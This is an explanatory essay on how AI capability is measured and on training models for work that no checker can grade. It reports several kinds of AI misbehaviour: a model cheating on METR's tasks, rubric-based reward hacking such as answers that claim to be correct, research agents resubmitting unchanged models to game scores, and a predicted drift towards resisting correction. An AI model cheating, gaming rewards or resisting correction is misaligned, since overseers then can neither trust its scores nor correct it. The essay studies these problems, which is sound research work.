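A model's time horizon can depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Based on these tasks alone, its horizon would be below, at or above eight hours, respectively.

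METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success gives credit for an ability the model didn't demonstrate. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, as they did in the chess evaluation.

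METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a sensible way to assess one model, but the result can't serve as independent evidence for the trend.

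### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents it as a test of how efficiently a system learns something new. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Each level has a winning condition, but the player has to discover it.

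The score depends on the number of moves, and thinking between moves doesn't affect it. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a fairly efficient human needed by the number the system needed, and squares the result. If the human took 10 moves and the system took 20, the system scores 25%, and if the system took 100 it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation caps the credit for using fewer moves than the human.

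The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed, so 100% isn't a typical person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of results for Astra on the same private games.

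| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only what it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the history when it becomes too long. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

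OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. It found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest moves as the history grew. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The complaint is reasonable, since human testers could remember their plans between moves. But the official harness has the advantage of treating every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

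OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, and a footnote explains that Astra used a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch story made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

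The lead over Claude Opus 5 is harder to judge. Strands Agents, which develops software for AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% when it used the Strands harness. Nobody appears to have checked this figure, but if Opus 5 scores as well on the private games, most of the gap in OpenAI's table comes from the difference in harnesses.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. It did not conclude that Astra was a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite aims, unlike open-ended real-world problems. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it did not change its standard after the result.

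### What counts as AGI?

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a very wide range of abilities, but organisations define it differently. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

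A system could meet one definition without the other. Suppose that, after years of training on office work, it did every existing office job better than people but learned new games slowly. It would fail ARC Prize's definition but might meet OpenAI's, depending on whether office work makes up most of the economy's valuable work and on how value is measured.

Forecasters need a definition of AGI precise enough to settle whether a prediction came true. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, uses specific tests in two of its questions. One covers "weakly general" AI, defined as a single system that can pass a text-based test of imitating human conversation, answer common-sense and school mathematics questions, and learn an old video game. The other covers a general system that can pass a harder conversation test, answer exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car.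 The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead asks about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Definition | Forecasters | Median date, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | About 1,800 users | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general | About 1,900 users | October 2032 |
| FRI | Its panel of experts | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
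| FRI | Superforecasters, people with very good forecasting records | 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The 2028 and 2050 forecasts come from different groups of people using different definitions, so the gap between them is not simply a disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Metaculus users choose to take part, while FRI recruits a panel. Two narrower comparisons partly separate the effects of group and definition. On Metaculus, the more demanding definition changes the date by about four years among roughly similar users. Under FRI's definition, a change of forecasters changes it by three years. Neither comparison shows how much of the remaining gap comes from FRI's stricter wording.

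FRI's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving. Its experts put the chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 at 80%. If someone with that view gives 2050 as their median date assuming AGI arrives, they are giving only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and their date for a 50% chance would be later.

The Metaculus questions have winning conditions, or nearly so, but developers could build a system that passes the listed tests without being useful for much else. OpenAI's definition is closer to what many people mean by AGI, but nobody could say exactly when a system had met it. FRI relies on agreement among its panel, much as the Clay Mathematics Institute relies on acceptance by mathematicians.

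### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies have a narrower reason to measure general ability, since progress might accelerate sharply if AI systems could do all the work of developing their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of this work AI does, and gives Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at level 3, where it does large chunks of work under close direction. It "leads" at level 4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

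According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The headline figure depends heavily on which level is used as the threshold. It would have been more than 90% with level 3 and zero with level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

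The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose the 26% represented hours and AI reduced those hours to zero. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so by Amdahl's law the whole project would go only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. AI may also speed up the tasks it doesn't lead, but The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

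In May, METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

In November METR published a more detailed assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data. It says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who could see that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from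 Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

OpenAI uses a job title instead of an index. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful attempts over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

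Whether this describes an intern is partly subjective, since human interns also need help. OpenAI warns that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, and that researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks AI does worst as it takes over the rest. People still set the company's research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote.

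### Giving an agent the whole question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when nobody directs the research along the way. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about how to detect changes in the kind of data a model is given.

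An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credits for experiments. For each question, an author from the original paper then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budgets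 unspent.

Twelve of the study's collaborators made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Most of those who answered also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen.

The researchers then gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in similar ways. However, it reported a negative finding honestly, even though it had often cheated on METR's tasks. One run can't show why, but the reason may be that an open research question has no hidden answer to extract.

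Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published their reviews and logs, except for logs from the paper that was still private, so that others could check their interpretation. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model and planned further experiments with newer models.

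These rejections are compatible with the companies' figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its employees progress from carrying out tasks specified by others, to designing an approach, to deciding which problems are worth working on. An agent could lead a quarter of the tasks in a laboratory because a person has divided the project into tasks and will notice when the project isn't making progress. Kirgis and colleagues removed most of that human guidance. They also concede that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research of this kind rather than steady improvement on a fixed measure.

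### Can a flawed number still show a trend?

The best defence of these numbers is that they don't have to be accurate to be useful. When METR evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it could only place the 50% time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. That range was enough to conclude that the model was in line with the trend and posed little additional risk of automating AI research.

Anthropic claims that time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol represents about 18 months of progress. That is far too much uncertainty for a decision about one model, but we could still detect growth that continued for five years.

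If a measure is always wrong by the same factor, it still shows relative changes accurately. If Anthropic's grader had always reported twice the true share of work that Claude leads, the reported rise from less than 1% to 26% would still mean that the true share grew more than 26-fold. The same applies to ARC-AGI-3, as long as readers compare scores from one harness.

The defence is weaker if the error grows with the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than earlier models, so METR's choice of scoring rule affected its result more. Anthropic's index could have a similar problem if the company upgrades the Claude model that assigns the levels, because a more lenient grader would raise the figure even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could test for this by having the old grader and a few people rate a sample of the tasks the new one has rated.

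## Training AI on work that no checker can grade

Errors in a score matter more in training than in tracking a trend, because training changes the model in whatever way raises the score. Developers can use Lean to score the logic of a proof, but no program can decide whether the proof is well explained, whether medical advice suits the patient or whether a research question was worth asking. To train a model on such work, developers have to get the score from another source or limit how far they optimize the model for it.

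### Turning a marking scheme into a reward

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for grading work that has no single right answer. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a second language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculated the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of the criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria describe a mistake, and an answer earns their weight of 0.9 by avoiding it.

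An invented rubric for the exposition of a proof might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Proof A | Proof B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the theorem and its conditions precisely | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the main idea before using it | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Points out the hardest step | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Credits the earlier results it uses | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Works through a small example | 0.3 | No | Yes |
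| Avoids long passages on routine steps | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 3.6/4.6 ≈ 0.78 | 3.7/4.6 ≈ 0.80 |

Proof B adds a citation and an example, but its routine algebra makes the argument hard to find. Many readers would prefer A, yet training would push the model towards proofs like B. Raising the last weight to 1.1 would rank A above B, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with a reference answer to work from for most questions. They then trained a small model on rewards based on these rubrics. In the best method, a judge read the rubric and gave each answer a single overall mark instead of adding up the criteria's weights. They compared this with training on a judge's overall mark out of ten, given without a rubric. The rubric method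 scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the 31% gain may reflect that judge's biases. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to attribute to such biases, because its questions have fixed answers.

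Rubrics can also help where a checker exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that researchers have used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a test of the final answer would miss.

### Higher marks for worse answers

A judge may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain. Even a judge that makes no mistakes may use a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

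Researchers trained the same small model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they asked three leading models to check the criteria for which the small model had newly earned credit. On medical questions, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

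The stronger judge did not solve the problem of omissions. The three leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. People can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it might mislead. The rubric for proofs above similarly puts 80% of its weight on things to include. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline, because they didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric and used only AI models as evaluators.

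*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical consultations. Training raised the answers' coverage of the rubric by five points but lowered their appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half the untrained model's level. The same judge scored both, so the difference came from the criteria. Judges from two other model families, working without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model.

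A rising total score can also hide a decline in one aspect of quality. Xia, Xu and Shi observed this in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) when they split rubrics into separate dimensions. They compared answers with each other within each dimension, so that a dimension with many criteria could not dominate, and report more stable improvement. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which answers earn high scores by claiming to be correct. At one stage of training, all eight answers received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the model could no longer learn from the rubric score which answer was better.

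*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, so that the model never optimises the same list twice. This may stop the model from specialising in one list, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts.

### How well can models mark proofs?

Judging a proof is easier when the judge only has to pass or fail it and can compare it with a correct one. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave several models an Olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human graders' pass-or-fail decisions 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time. Marking the sample cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus.

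These percentages look better than they are, because a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the graders 71.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for the judge that fails everything and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72 and Opus 0.68, a difference too small to rank them.

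Grayzel then tested three cheap judges on the full set of 1,000 proofs, called IMO-GradingBench, and on a second set, ProofBench.

| Judge | κ on IMO-GradingBench (1,000 proofs) | κ on ProofBench (435 proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The ranking of the judges reversed completely between the two sets of proofs, so a developer who chose the best judge on the first set would have had the worst one on the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a strict grader, passed 81% of the proofs that experts had passed in the first set but only 61% in the second.

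Requiring all three judges to pass a proof reduced false passes, but human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three passed. Most of these were near misses, with a human mark of 4 or 5 out of 7, which the judges couldn't give. The three judges together passed about 7% of the proofs that humans had failed. If mistakes on different proofs were independent, a model that wrote ten wrong proofs of a theorem would have about an even chance of getting at least one accepted, and training would reward it for that proof. A new theorem also has no reference solution, and Grayzel doesn't claim that the results apply without one.

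### Choosing from the better part of ordinary behaviour

A developer can limit how hard a system pursues its score instead of improving the score. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for this called the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program whose objective is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A program that maximises profit will choose the most profitable plan even if it crashes the market. A quantilizer starts with the plans that ordinary traders might follow, ranks them by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

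Let D(a) be the probability that an ordinary trader chooses plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D. Sampling only from them multiplies the probability of each by 1/q and reduces that of every other plan to zero, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan. If c(a) is the harm done by plan a, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

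The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, or 100 times when q = 0.01. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million causes a crash that costs $1 billion, and the others do no harm. The expected harm is then $1,000 for ordinary behaviour and at most $100,000 for the quantilizer. If the crash plan is also the most profitable, the maximiser will choose it and cause the full $1 billion of harm.

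This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. It also caps the probability of every action, which a KL penalty does not. If ordinary behaviour produces an overrated answer once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it at most once in ten million. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because an answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples.

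The guarantee covers harm alone, not harm minus unmeasured benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary proofs contain an insight with a value of 100, the other half contain confusion with a value of −100, and the score measures neither. The average unmeasured effect is zero, but if the confusing proofs score higher, a quantilizer will choose only those. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer has no guarantee if the effects missing from the score can be good or bad without limit.

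Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its reward for leaning forward, and reinforcement learning made it lean until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better on the true aim than full optimisation in all three games. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than imitating all the demonstrations in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

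A quantilizer is much less useful for goals that ordinary behaviour almost never achieves. If one ordinary attempt in a billion would prove a famous conjecture, setting q to 0.01 raises the chance to one in ten million at best. A q small enough to make success likely would also let expected harm grow by a factor of up to a billion. The bound on expected harm also weakens quickly over a long project. With q at 0.01, a system that quantilizes each of ten steps separately can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by up to 100¹⁰. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one contributor called training a quantilizer an open problem.

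### Treating the written objective as evidence

A system could also use its written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as *inverse reward design*. The system assumes that the designer chose an objective that worked well in the situations the designer had in mind, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | objective) ∝ P(objective | goal) × P(goal).

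Suppose a designer rewards short proofs after seeing only examples in which the shorter proof was also the clearer one. The designer could care only about length or could also care about clarity. The system has a proof that it could shorten by deleting the explanation. It assigns an 80% probability to the goal of length alone, under which the cut is worth 10, and 20% to a goal that includes clarity, under which the cut is worth −20. The expected value of cutting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the system cuts. If the cut were worth −50 under the goal that includes clarity, the expected value would be −2 and the system would leave the explanation in.

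An *assistance game* adds a person who can correct the system. Both receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The system learns this from what the person says and does. In the example, asking first lets the system make the cut only when the designer wants it, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking is worthwhile if it subtracts less than 4 from this value.

This calculation depends on how accurately the system models people. If the system wrongly assigns 99% probability to length alone, it expects 9.7 from cutting and 9.9 from asking, so it won't ask if doing so subtracts more than 0.2. The more confident the system is in a mistaken belief, the fewer chances people have to correct it. The system can also misread what people do. If its model doesn't allow for tiredness, a tired editor who approves everything looks much like a satisfied one.

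*Take Goodhart Seriously* also objects that even one person's preferences rarely fit a consistent utility function. Mathematicians who haven't decided how much clarity matters can't give the system a fixed reward to learn, and the system may get different answers from different mathematicians.

### Principles that a model has to interpret

Developers can also write general principles and have a model apply them to each case. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 that uses one fixed set of principles for all tasks. A model revises its own answers to follow the principles, then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model on those choices. Anthropic has since published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published a "Model Spec" that describes how its models should behave.

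A principle can cover cases that nobody listed. "Help the reader understand why the theorem is true" applies in every branch of mathematics, and it counts against Proof B's padding without mentioning padding. But it leaves nearly all the judging to the model. One model might interpret it as a reason to add detail and another as a reason to cut, and a developer could defend either reading. Principles can also conflict, such as one that answers should be complete and another that they should be brief.

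The rubric experiments provide some indirect evidence that principles need translating into specifics. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of generic ones. But they got their best results by letting the judge weigh those criteria itself, so the translation shouldn't be too rigid. Tao's demand for a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof" would make a good principle. A model could try to follow it, but somebody would still have to judge whether it had succeeded.

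### Ten alignment failures as scored targets

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, is open-ended. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) turned part of it into scores that AI agents could raise. The project, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, covered ten alignment failures.

| Failure | Behaviour that lowers the score |
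|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Acting covertly or harmfully to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Contradicting the model's own belief under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
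| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the content |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing the answer |

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and calculated the fraction of it that a method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps has an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

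Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared their results. The researchers barred them from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers, and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at tests of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

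Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Most of the gains also appeared under Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so using several proxies at once seems to have helped.

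For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The scoring was strict, and on three of the failures, no human idea that passed the capability tests scored above zero.

The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. Anthropic also reports that Claude closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for people. The 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals, whereas the 85% is the average of the best results from several searches. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method performed only 20% better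 than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

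In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. This training closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Petri was both the target and the measure this time, so the result lacks the independent test of the main experiment. Anthropic calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that procedure presumably has to address much more than these ten failures.

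The scores don't cover failures that nobody has a benchmark for, including rare ones and those that appear only after days of work. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

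Much alignment research has no such benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that a system was safe. The success on ten measurable failures doesn't answer this objection, because the benchmarks supplied supervision that would be missing from these tasks.

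### Does general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* points out that an objective can differ from what developers intend, and that limited data, computing power and model size prevent training from fully achieving even a well-written objective. Under theorems such as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, these errors can do damage if their tails are much heavier than the goal's. Developers can't measure the tails because they can't write down the goal, so they can't know in advance where the damage will begin. In systems that act on their own, the paper predicts that the damage will include resistance to correction and, eventually, an irreversible loss of human control.

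The paper calls the harmful case a "plausible default", which is more than its premises establish. It acknowledges that its theorems cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no reason to think it is heavy. Still, over-optimisation has appeared in enough experiments, including those with rubrics, that a developer would be unwise to assume the harmful case won't occur.

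It may be possible to detect the turning point even if nobody can predict it. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained their model with the weak judge on medical questions, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score from the weak judge kept rising. They also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the score from the three leading models peaked.

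With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training, so a rule to stop at step 200 would have wasted progress, though it would have helped in the other case. The paper suggests stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. But nobody can tell whether the margin is wide enough if they can't locate the turning point. The experiments also give little support for restricting capacity, since false credit grew by about 25 percentage points in each of the models tested, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, though all three are small by current standards.

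A quantilizer is closer to a principled limit because its bound doesn't depend on where the proxy fails. Using one requires only that people can tolerate, say, 100 times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. That is plausible for writing up proofs, but much less so for running a power grid, where an ordinary mistake can be disastrous.

The argument for setting a limit in advance is strongest where developers would detect a problem too late to fix it. A developer who over-trains a model on a rubric for exposition can go back to an earlier version, and mathematicians can rewrite the bad proofs. But if a system has learned to resist correction, the developer may not be able to undo the training.
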